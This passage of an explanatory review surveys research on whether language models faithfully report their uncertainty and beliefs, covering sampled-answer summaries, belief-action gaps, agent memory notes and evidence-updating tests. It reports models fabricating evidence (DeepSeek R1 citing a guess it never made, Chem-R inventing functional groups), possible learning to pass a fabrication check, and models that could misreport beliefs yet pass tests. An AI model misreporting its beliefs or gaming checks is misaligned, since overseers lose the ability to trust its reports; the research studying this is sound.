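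### Filling in the missing word

The test uses a second model as a judge, in this case Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. One word is hidden in a fresh answer from the model under test. The judge predicts that word twice, once given the summary and once given 50 sampled answers.

In their worked example, the question is who was Australia's first prime minister. The summary gives Edmund Barton 70 percent and adds that it could also be Andrew Fisher or "Edmund Deakin". The fresh answer reads "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." The judge's predictions are:

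| Missing word | After the summary | After the 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Barton | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Deakin | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. If all pairs of different words count as equally far apart, the distance here is about 0.10. SelfReflect averages this distance over every word, except common ones like "the", in 50 fresh answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset. Lower scores are better.

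No prime minister was named Edmund Deakin (the second was Alfred Deakin). This error doesn't affect the score, because a good summary has to report the model's mistakes too.

Because of the averaging, SelfReflect penalizes a summary only slightly for leaving out a rare answer. An answer that appears in 2 percent of samples has little effect on the judge's predictions, so the penalty for omitting it is roughly proportional to that 2 percent, whereas under KL divergence it would be infinite. SelfReflect is therefore much better at detecting the omission of Marseille in this example than the omission of something like the expired certificate, if the model names the certificate only once in a hundred samples.

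### Does the score detect omissions?

To test SelfReflect, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good and bad summaries of another model's sampled answers to 3,000 questions. The bad summaries changed key facts. SelfReflect gave the good summary the better score in 98.8 percent of pairs, only slightly more often than an ordinary model judge that reads the samples and rates the summary, which did so in 98.3 percent.

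The harder comparison was with summaries that contained only accurate statements but left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect still preferred the complete summary in 93.2 percent of pairs, while the ordinary judge did so in only 47.3 percent. When the worse summary gave just the most common answer, SelfReflect preferred the complete one in 85 percent of pairs and the judge in 19 percent. This is a problem for anyone who asks a model to grade another model's account of its uncertainty, because the grader will often prefer the less complete account.

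SelfReflect's scores also agreed with people's choices almost as well as people agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement was 0.69 between SelfReflect and the majority view of five raters, and 0.72 between individual raters.

SelfReflect is best for comparing ways of writing summaries over many questions, because it is less reliable for a single summary. On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could calculate the exact error in a summary's percentages, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with those errors, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary judge. Averaged over the whole dataset, both ranked the ways of writing summaries correctly.

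### What the models wrote

The researchers tested 20 open models on trivia and other factual questions. The baseline gave only the model's most likely answer. They compared it with asking the model to reason about the possible answers and then summarize them, and with "sample and summarize", in which the model answers the question 10 or 20 times and is then shown those answers and asked to summarize them. The table gives scores in thousandths for six of the models.

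| Model | Single answer | Reason, then summarize | Summarize 10 samples | Summarize 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning model) | 103 | 104 | 90 | 89 |

Reasoning usually made the summary less faithful than a bare answer. Only three small models improved, by one or two points. Giving the models their own samples worked much better, and on one subset of questions the resulting summaries scored about as well as summaries written by people (88 versus 90).

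On about half the questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time, so the bare answer was the ideal summary. This is why a bare answer, which never mentions an alternative, could beat an attempt to list them all. The reasoned summaries offered several answers on 36 percent of questions even though the samples agreed, and on only 7 percent did they offer a single answer when the samples differed.

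For instance, all ten sampled answers dated the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition to 1988, but the summary added that it could have been as early as 1986. Asked when the Colombian town of Valdivia was founded, the model gave ten different dates, from 1616 to 1886. Its summary rightly expressed uncertainty, but the two dates it suggested, both in 1679, were not among the ten.

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the summaries hedge about equally often whether or not the samples vary. That's a little too strong, since the summaries hedged on 67 percent of the questions where the samples agreed and 85 percent of those where they didn't. On SimpleQA, the hardest set of questions, the rates were nearly the same, at 91 percent where the samples agreed and 88 percent where they didn't.

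Some of the unfaithfulness may come from the reasoning prompt, which tells the model to consider "all possible answers to this question" rather than the answers it would give if asked again. A historian who always answers 1988 might still mention 1986 if you asked her for the possibilities. The reasoned summaries included the correct answer slightly more often than the bare answers did (74 against 71 percent), so they were arguably more useful to a reader even though they described the model's own answers badly.

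Training didn't fix the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries that it had written from its own samples. After 20 passes through one dataset, its score on the training questions improved from 93 to 87 (lower is better). On new questions from the same dataset it only improved from 94 to 93, and on a different dataset it got worse, so the model seems to have memorized particular summaries. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the good summaries over bare answers, didn't help at all. Both methods were tried on only one fairly small model, so these results don't rule out that training could work.

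The evidence is narrower than the abstract's claim that modern models are incapable of this "across the board". Even the February 2026 version covers only open models with up to about 100 billion parameters, none newer than spring 2025. It's an open question how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

With ten samples, sample and summarize took more than twice as long as a single answer, and the summary will probably leave out any answer that doesn't turn up in those ten. A good score also doesn't guarantee a readable summary. Pasting in all 50 samples would probably score very well, so the researchers report length alongside the score.

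### Do samples show what a model believes?

SelfReflect assumes that a summary should report how often a model gives each answer. But a model can be told the right probabilities and still produce answers at the wrong rates. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models to draw random values from simple distributions described in the prompt, such as picking from a set with equal probability. The results failed statistical tests of fit, and using larger or more advanced models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, didn't fix this. So when a model names the network in 80 of 100 samples, its belief in that answer may not be 80 percent.

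We can judge whether the samples or the summary better represent a model's belief by looking at what the model does. If it gives a patient a 10 percent chance of heart disease but consistently acts as if the chance were 60 percent, the 10 percent isn't much use for predicting or explaining its decisions.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test this without looking inside the model. The model states each patient's probability of disease and, in a separate conversation, decides whether to diagnose the patient, rule the disease out or defer. If, among patients given a 30 percent chance, those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions contain information that the stated 30 percent left out. This is another sufficiency test, with the stated probability in place of the summary.

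The researchers ran the test on four diagnostic tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases per task, each repeated five times. All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed, but by different amounts. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 to 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama.

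A model can fail without hiding anything if it has a good belief but states it with random error. It might say 25 percent one time and 35 percent the next. A decision based on the same belief would then carry extra information because the stated number is noisy. Passing doesn't prove honesty either, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

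### Beliefs decoded from inside the model

Other researchers have tried to read beliefs from a model's internal activity. They usually use a probe, a simple formula trained to predict a fact, such as an opponent's hidden card, from the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probes with the stated answers and actions of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of games. For four of the five hidden facts they tested, the probe was more accurate than the model's answer to a direct question.

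They then asked how much a model would earn if it chose the best action given the decoded belief. In the simplest game, the model chooses A or B over many rounds against an opponent with fixed habits. Acting on the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's play closed only 34 percent of the gap between random choice and perfect play, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have been better than their actual play.

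Part of the explanation is that Llama was biased toward the label A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Improving the model's beliefs about its opponent would not remove this bias.

Early in a game, the decoded beliefs moved by about the amount Bayes' rule requires, but later they moved too little. In the A-or-B game, the correlation between their changes and the correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

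These decoded numbers may not be the model's beliefs, because the researchers trained the probes on thousands of games with the right answers attached, and the models had no such help when they answered in words. Yamin and colleagues make this criticism of probes in general. As a check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw game history. It did badly on the harder facts, which suggests that the models had worked those out themselves. But it did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's habits, which are roughly a tally of past moves. The payoff comparison relies on those habits, so it shows that the models failed to use easily available information, but it's weaker evidence that they had formed a hidden belief.

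Pushing the internal activity towards a different belief also had only a modest effect. In the A-or-B game, it shifted the models' choices in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. The problem may be shrinking in newer models. The researchers compared GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs with its play. The gap largely closed when the model had two actions to choose from, but reopened when it had three.

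In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed gpt-oss-20b through 3,194 decisions in a small maze, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe as illustrative, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured and what it reported about its surroundings. The favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of the model's six reports switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1 percent). The favoured move therefore usually changed without a visible correction to the model's reports about the maze.

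Their main measure, the belief-action gap, is the value the model loses by taking its chosen move instead of the move that is best given its decoded belief. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, even though the decoded belief about the maze became less precise. Both figures depend on a weak estimate of the value the model assigns to each position. In new positions, this estimate predicted 29 percent of moves before reasoning and 45 percent after, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25 percent. The wall cases and the 2.1 percent figure don't depend on this estimate.

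### Evidence for a shared belief

These results could suggest that a model has no single belief to report and only gives separate answers to separate prompts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this directly and found it describes weak models much better than strong ones.

The researchers gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or whether to accept a bet. The researchers assumed that the model had a single hidden degree of belief about each case, which all 16 answers reflected with some noise. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

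For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one gave no detectable improvement. Stated probabilities also measured the hidden number fairly well, especially in the strongest models.

This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability can be informative, and it is compatible with the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. A stated probability can measure a belief well and still leave out a little of what drives the decision.

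But every question in this study had two possible answers, and the prompt named them. Asking whether a patient has kidney disease gives the model that hypothesis. A model could answer all 16 prompts consistently and still fail to mention kidney disease when asked what might be wrong with the patient.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change considerably as it reasons. The probability a model gives in a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the one it had reached when it acted.

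### What a test that reads only text can miss

Suppose a model's summary of the server failure names the network and the bad release but not the certificate. A text-only test would correctly record an omission, because the summary doesn't tell its reader about the certificate. But the model may not have ruled the certificate out, and if it had access to the server, it might check the expiry date first.

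That action alone wouldn't prove much either. Checking a date takes a second, so it can be worth doing even when an expired certificate is very unlikely to be the cause. A better test would collect many failures in which the model stated the same probability that an expired certificate was the cause. If it checked the date more often when the certificate had expired, it was acting on information that its stated probabilities left out. This test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs the time a check takes against the harm of a longer outage.

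The text a model writes can affect its choices, so dismissing it as mere commentary is also an error. Okcu and colleagues inserted a one-sentence claim into the model's reasoning that its second-favourite move was correct. The model switched to that move every time its confidence in its original move was below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases even when its confidence was at least 0.95. Pushing its internal activity towards a chosen move worked only 3.6 percent of the time, no better than pushing in a random direction. Sobotka and colleagues likewise found that writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal but didn't reliably improve their play.

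## Agents' written notes: dropped facts and false memories in ABBEL

What a model writes matters even more when it will see nothing else at the next step. An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions and sees the result of each, builds up a long record of what it has done. Rereading that record at every step takes a lot of compute, so many systems have the agent keep a short running summary instead. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) studies a strict version of this, in which the agent writes down what it currently believes, called its belief state, and then loses access to everything that came before.

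### Two calls per step

The agent begins with a note that it has no beliefs yet. After each action, the system calls the model twice:

1. The model receives the rules of the task, its old note, its last action and the newest observation, and writes a new note.
2. The model receives the rules and the new note, and chooses the next action.

An exact posterior could go through this loop without losing anything useful. After the first error message, the engineer in the server example had probabilities of 0.31, 0.37, 0.05 and 0.28 for her four causes. If later evidence meets the independence condition, she can discard the log and keep only those four numbers for the next update. Control theorists proved in the 1960s that an agent acting on the posterior alone can do as well as one that remembers everything.

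A written note gives no such guarantee. If the engineer writes "probably the network, maybe the release", the note leaves out the disk and the certificate, as well as the odds between the two remaining causes.

### What the notes cost

Lidayan and colleagues tested three models on five kinds of task, with 40 of each kind. In Wordle, the agent has six guesses to find a five-letter word. In Mastermind, it has twelve guesses to find a four-digit code, and learns only how many digits are in the right place and how many belong somewhere else. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the agent asks questions to identify a topic or a city. In Customer Service, it diagnoses a fault from a customer's replies. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the answers in the last three.

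Success rates were up to 50 percent lower for DeepSeek V3, 58 percent lower for DeepSeek R1 and 17 percent lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than when the same model had its full history. These are each model's worst results, and some settings showed no clear loss. With 40 tasks, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so Gemini's fall could be partly chance, but the DeepSeek models' falls are too large for chance to explain. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may lose less.

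The researchers also ran a version in which the model wrote the same kind of note but kept its history. Where notes alone did much worse than full history, this version generally did better than notes alone. The missing history therefore caused the problem, not the extra work of writing notes.

### A guess that never happened

The paper's example of a false memory comes from DeepSeek R1 in a game of Mastermind. The secret code was 4518. R1's note ruled out 0, 6 and 9 and left twelve possible codes, all beginning with 45. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the other was not in the code. Only three of its twelve codes fit that result: 4518, 4527 and 4537.

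But R1's reasoning then cited "previous feedback" on a third guess, 4578, which had supposedly produced a partial match. According to the researchers, R1 had never made that guess. From the imaginary feedback it concluded that 7 must be the last digit, and its new note listed only 4527 and 4537. The note therefore gave the true code a probability of zero, when it should have been one third if the three codes were equally likely.

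On the next call, R1 has only that note, which now also lists 1 and 8 as excluded digits with no reason given. Suppose R1 guesses 4527. The feedback would be that two digits are in the right place and the other two are not in the code, which fits neither code on its list. That would show that something in the note was wrong, but not what. With the full history, R1 could recheck its earlier guesses and find that 4518 was the only code left. Lidayan and colleagues describe a general pattern in which models correct themselves when an observation contradicts the note but may not have enough turns left to recover.

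Other errors come from bad reasoning about real observations. For example, the researchers mention an agent assuming that a secret code can't contain repeated digits. Only 5,040 of the 10,000 possible codes have four different digits, so this assumption rules out nearly half of them. Once the assumption is in the note, the agent can't easily distinguish it in later calls from something it learned from the results of its guesses.

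A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, made a worse mistake on a lock with three different digits. It guessed 012, and the feedback showed that 0 was in the lock but not in the first position, and that 1 and 2 were not in the lock. Its new note began "Position 1 can be '1' or '2'", the two digits just eliminated. The feedback had left 84 possible combinations, and the note ruled out all of them.

Some errors are much harder to spot. In a question-answering task, the agent had to say whether the building at 200 West Street was taller than another building, but its note recorded an answer about 110 West 7th Street. The paper presents this note as an example of conciseness and doesn't mention the wrong address.

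### Counting invented claims

Lidayan and colleagues found these errors by reading notes, and they don't report how often each kind occurs. Counting invented evidence requires a way to check every claim. Chemistry provides one, because a molecule either contains a particular group of atoms or it doesn't. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, used this to count invented claims in reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer.

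Their program searches the trace for names of functional groups, such as carboxylic acid, using a fixed list of names and synonyms. It then looks for each group in the question, the model's answer and, where the task has one, the reference answer. A group that appears in none of them counts as fabricated. If a trace mentions an acid, an amide and a benzene ring, and only the ring is missing from all of these texts, one of the three claims counts as fabricated.

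One of the researchers, a chemist who didn't know the program's verdicts, checked 257 extracted claims and confirmed that 249 were correct extractions. Nobody measured how many claims the program missed. The program also treats a false claim as supported if the model's wrong answer contains the same group, so it catches only fairly blatant inventions.

Even so, it caught many fabrications. Across twelve kinds of task, the model with the lowest fabrication rate of the four released still fabricated about one claim in seven. On 3,300 tasks that asked for a molecule matching a description, 35 percent of the traces from Chem-R, a chemistry model, contained at least one fabrication. Chem-R gave exactly the right molecule 41 percent of the time, and about 31 percent of those correct answers had a fabrication in the trace. The fabrication score had almost no correlation with whether the answer was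 right, so checking only the answers would not detect the fabrications.

The researchers then replaced true claims in the trace with false ones and had the model answer again. Of 669 answers that had been correct, 5 percent became wrong. The same kind of change to the question made 41 percent wrong. Chem-R seems to have relied mostly on the question and little on its own claims about functional groups. Other parts of the trace mattered more, especially partial drafts of the molecule in chemical notation.

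An agent in ABBEL lacks this protection. R1 could not see its earlier guesses after inventing a guess, whereas Chem-R could still see the question after inventing a benzene ring. A false claim can therefore do much more harm in a note than in a reasoning trace.

### Rewarding accurate notes

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model only for the outcome of the whole task, so if an agent invents a memory and still succeeds, training reinforces the invention. Li and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers left Chem-R's rate of fabricated claims almost unchanged, at 22.6 percent compared with 22.1 before. They then continued the training but rewarded accuracy only when the model's trace contained no fabrication. The rate fell to 4.3 percent, with no measurable loss in task performance. Some of this improvement may come from learning to pass the check, because the new model wrote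 its complete answer inside the trace more often, and later claims could then match that answer.

Lidayan and colleagues apply the same idea to notes and call it belief grading. During training, the model writes an alternative version of each note from the same inputs. A grader scores both, and training makes the better one more likely. After a sufficiently bad note, grading stops for the rest of that game so that later notes aren't penalized for an error they inherited.

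For the three-digit lock, the grader works out from the full history which digits are still possible in each position. A note scores 1 if it matches this result exactly and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the models on digits and tested them on letters. The table gives the average number of wrong guesses per game.

| Trained agent | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 8.3 |
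| Notes, rewarded for outcome only | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Notes, with belief grading | 9.0 | 8.3 |

Belief grading closed the gap, and the 7B agent used 60 percent less memory than its full-history counterpart. The 7B agent also appeared to outperform that counterpart, but the difference is within the noise of three training runs.

Checking each position separately can miss a dropped fact, though. After the guess of 0, 1 and 2 described above, a note could list the correct possible digits for every position but omit that 0 must be somewhere in the lock. That note would get a perfect score while allowing 294 combinations instead of 84.

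The second test was collaborative coding. The agent gets a vague request for a Python function, asks a simulated user up to ten questions, and submits code that must pass ten hidden tests. No program can compute the correct note here, so the grader measures how well the model can reconstruct the user's latest reply from the new note:

grade = log P(latest reply | task instructions, old note, last action, new note)

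A note gets a low grade if it leaves out what the user just said, because the omission makes the reply hard to guess. According to the paper's introduction, grading cut the gap with full history from 21 to 8 percent. The detailed results don't quite match that figure. The gap fell from 12 to 8 percent in hidden tests passed and from 20 to 9 percent in tasks fully solved.

This grade penalizes only one kind of omission. The formula includes the old note, so a new note loses no marks for dropping a fact the old one contained. Only the reward for the final result discourages such omissions.

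Even without any grading, trained agents with notes did about as well as agents with full histories at looking up answers to as many as 16 separate questions. Collecting facts in a written note seems to be easier than tracking which possibilities those facts leave open.

### Evidence or hypotheses

Two notes from the fifteenth turn of Twenty Questions games show what an agent has to choose between. The answer was "waistcoat" each time.

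Gemini's note lists fifteen numbered facts, one for each answer it had received, and ends without a leading candidate. R1's much shorter note describes a strapless bridal garment and names three kinds of bridal top as the main possibilities, without separating the answers R1 received from its own conclusions. Neither agent was close to the correct answer, a waistcoat. One of Gemini's facts, that the garment has short sleeves, is wrong for a waistcoat, but an agent that came to doubt it could remove it and reconsider the other fourteen. A later call working from R1's note would have very little evidence to reconsider.

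Keeping everything has a cost too. Gemini's notes in this game grew longer than the history they were meant to replace.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAMB* that a note of limited length must leave out either some evidence or some hypotheses, because written beliefs express uncertainty by listing alternatives and repeat the shared evidence for each one. As a result, the agent either forgets what it has found or settles on one explanation too early.

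Suppose the shared evidence takes 40 words and each hypothesis takes 10. Five hypotheses that each repeat the evidence need 5 × (40 + 10) = 250 words. Stating the evidence once reduces the total to 40 + 5 × 10 = 90 words.

That calculation also shows the weak point in the argument, because a writer can state the evidence just once. R1 did this in its Mastermind note, which had one line of excluded digits followed by a compact list of codes. The argument still holds in a weaker form. Under a fixed limit, words used for evidence leave less room for hypotheses, and an agent needs both unless its hypotheses carry exact probabilities. If they do, it could discard the evidence, as the engineer could discard her log.

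### Labels, vectors and an outside calculator

Researchers have built and tested at least three workarounds: attaching a confidence label to each claim, storing the hypotheses as numbers inside the model, and having a separate program do the calculation.

In *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the note as a list of short claims and marks each with one of seven terms, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model acts on that list and the newest observation. The researchers trained both models on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for two small Qwen models.

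| Version | 3B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven labels | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Note-writer frozen, only the acting model trained | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Frozen note-writer, plain summaries | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| No notes, trained on the full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the difference of more than 30 points between the first and fourth rows to the loss of uncertainty in plain summaries. But the note-writer in the fourth row also was not trained alongside the acting model. The first two rows are a fairer test of the labels, where the finer scale added 4.5 and 14 points.

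The labels were not very accurate. When they were converted to probabilities, their average Brier score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 expected from answering 50 percent to everything, though the paper mistakenly describes it as below that chance level. The conversion may explain part of the poor score, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of zero, which gives the largest possible error when the claim is true.

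Labelling claims one at a time also loses the connections between them. Ding and colleagues give the example of a mug that is either in a cabinet or in a sink. A note could assign each place a probability of 0.5. If an agent treated the two claims as independent, it would assign a probability of 0.25 to the mug being in both places and 0.25 to its being in neither.

LAMB avoids this by storing whole hypotheses. One would have the mug in the cabinet and not in the sink, and another the reverse, each with a weight of one half, so the two impossible cases get zero. The system keeps eight hypotheses as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, plus one shared vector for the evidence. After each action, it compares how well each hypothesis predicted the result:

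signal for hypothesis i = log P(result | hypothesis i) − average of the same quantity over all eight

LAMB passes the likelihood to a trained network, which revises the hypotheses and then recalculates their weights. An exact Bayesian update would instead multiply each weight directly by the likelihood. LAMB's update resembles this but isn't guaranteed to match it.

Ding and colleagues trained LAMB on top of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using expert demonstrations and facts from the simulator. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, LAMB completed 92.5 percent of tasks within 30 actions, compared with 86.5 percent for PABU, a system that keeps written notes on its progress. On a set of science experiments, LAMB scored 83.5 percent and PABU 61.5 percent. Agent-BRACE scored 30.5 percent in ALFWorld and 28 percent on the science experiments, but its gap with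 LAMB is weak evidence about labels versus vectors because the two systems also learned in very different ways.

The agents' behaviour is more informative. About 20 percent of PABU's actions in ALFWorld repeated a failed action without fixing the cause of the failure, while LAMB never did this. In a separate test with only 24 cases, a reader model had to pick out an earlier observation from four candidates after eight further steps. It succeeded every time with LAMB's shared vector or the full history, but only a third of the time with PABU's notes.

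The support for LAMB needing both hypotheses and shared evidence is weaker. Removing the hypotheses lowered success in ALFWorld from 92.5 to 86 percent, but removing the shared evidence lowered it only to 91.5 percent. The acting model still solved 80 percent of tasks when it received no belief, so ALFWorld doesn't require much memory.

The larger drawback is that nobody can read the vectors. A reader can see that 4518 is missing from R1's note, but finding the same omission in LAMB would require a probe.

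*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) takes the updating away from the language model. A separate program keeps the list of possible states, applies Bayes' rule after each observation, and shows the model only the resulting probabilities. If the situation can change between observations, the program first adjusts the probabilities for the effect of the model's action, then applies the new evidence. The arithmetic is exact, but the model can still choose a poor action.

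The main test was the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe scores an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two matching readings, the probability that this door is safe rises to 0.97 and the average score to about +6.7, so listening again is better than opening a door after one reading.

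When an external program gave GPT-4o the exact posterior, the model usually listened again and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. When it kept its own written belief, it opened a door immediately every time and was right in 32, the same as with no belief at all. A repeat with the exact posterior succeeded in only 21 of 25 games, so the program's advantage is uncertain. The written beliefs also scored as exactly 50:50 throughout, the value the researchers entered when a note contained no readable probabilities. The exact posterior may therefore have been compared with notes that barely tracked the odds.

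The average results didn't clearly differ on a larger task, attacking a simulated network with 64 possible states. The abstract describes six comparison methods and ten variations of the design, but the researchers ran only two of the methods and three of the variations because of the cost.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, tested a similar division of labour in which the model decides when to consult the belief. In their version of ALFWorld, the agent can ask where an object is and get a list of places ranked by probability. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of ten places and the agent finds one empty, the probability for each of the other nine rises from 1/10 to 1/9. They report that access to these beliefs improved performance without retraining the model. They built the beliefs by hand for each game to find out whether an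 accurate belief helps before trying to learn one.

Both external designs require someone to specify the possible states and the likelihoods in advance. The Belief-State Engine flags an observation that has zero probability under every listed state, which could alert an operator to a missing explanation. It would not have alerted the engineer who forgot the certificate, because her colleague's discovery was very improbable under her three causes but not impossible.

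## Adding, weakening and removing evidence

One way to test whether an agent's conclusion depends on the facts it cites is to change the evidence and see whether the belief changes too. Checking the agent's note for missing or invented facts doesn't reveal this dependence. If adding a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, removing it should divide them by the same number. A belief that doesn't change when we add or remove important evidence is therefore suspicious, although there can be good reasons for it.

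### One added sentence

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a one-line description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was to be true. In a separate conversation, each model got the same question with one extra sentence, written by a person to make the statement more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion.

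There were up to 240 scenes, each with one strengthening and one weakening sentence, and 15 combinations of model and settings. The extra sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" (fact) or "Someone said that" (hearsay). In all 15 combinations, the stated probability moved in the expected direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The table shows six of the combinations, and its last column gives the share of factual sentences that moved the probability the wrong way.

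| Model | Strengthener, fact | Strengthener, hearsay | Weakener, fact | Weakener, hearsay | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | +15.9 | +15.0 | −21.3 | −18.3 | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 | 16% |
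| OLMo-2 7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 | 16% |

The average is half the gap between the probability after the strengthener and the probability after the weakener. The starting probability cancels out, so the average can hide errors. If a model starts at 50 percent and goes to 70 after the strengthener and 55 after the weakener, it scores +7.5 even though the weakener raised the probability. The item-by-item count in the last column is therefore more informative. Across all 15 setups, the wrong-way share ranged from 5.0 to 24.8 percent.

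Some of those moves are not errors in updating. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, and when Jhang repeated the same prompt, Qwen3 8B's answers differed by almost 10 points on average. In each of the 15 setups, between 45 and 77 percent of the wrong-way moves were 10 points or smaller. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since the people who originally checked the data judged about 9 percent of the weakeners to be strengtheners. On a few items, 12 or 13 of the 15 setups moved the "wrong" way, which suggests a problem with those items.

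The bigger limitation is that nobody knows how far the probabilities should have moved. When the engineer reads the error message, her probability that the certificate has expired should rise from 0.05 to 0.28, but a rise to 0.06 or 0.95 would also pass this test because both are in the right direction. Jhang therefore doesn't claim that the models update too much or too little. To check the size of an update, researchers need a reference value, which they can compute from the model's own prior and likelihoods.

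The hearsay comparison allows a slightly stronger check, because Bayes' rule constrains how the two movements relate. The error message has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the certificate against a bad release. Suppose the engineer only hears about it from a colleague, who would mention it with probability 0.8 if it were in the log and 0.2 if it weren't. The probability of hearing the report is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the certificate is the cause and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 if the release is. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.8 but still favours the certificate. It could drop below 1 only if the colleague were more likely to report the message when it wasn't there than when it was.

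Hearsay should therefore move a belief less than fact does, and usually in the same direction. In 13 of the 15 setups, hearsay moved the models 2.0 to 8.9 points less. But in all seven setups for which Jhang reports the comparison, it produced more moves in the wrong direction. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose from 8 to 13 percent. In one item about two college football players in a game, the weakener claims that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability from 80 percent to 0 when this was stated as fact, but raised it to 100 when "someone said" it. Disbelieving the rumour would explain staying at 80, but not going up. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that people often say "someone said" about things they doubt.

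The measured update also depends on how the researcher asks for the probability. Models that give a single number often choose an extreme one, and a model that starts at 100 percent can't go any higher after a strengthener. Jhang therefore asked for five weighted estimates as well and averaged them. For OLMo-2, the share of answers within five points of 0 or 100 fell from 42 to 5 percent, but its average update also fell, from 20.0 to 6.3 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, extreme answers became somewhat rarer and the average update hardly changed. The format can therefore determine whether OLMo-2 appears to respond well or poorly to evidence.

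### Deleting the grounds for a conclusion

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tests whole investigations rather than the small step of adding one sentence. The model requests items from a case file over several turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing. The 731 cases are built from aviation, rail, shipping, chemical-safety and vehicle-defect reports and from real server failures, and the typical file has 115 items of evidence. Many official investigations end without a determined cause, so leaving a case open is often the right answer.

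In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two takeoffs and hit trees on the third. A later test found low compression in one engine cylinder, but the test was unsupervised, and the official report left the reason for the power loss undetermined. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, declared an engine failure and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash also closed the case, although it wrote that the precise reason for the low compression couldn't be determined.

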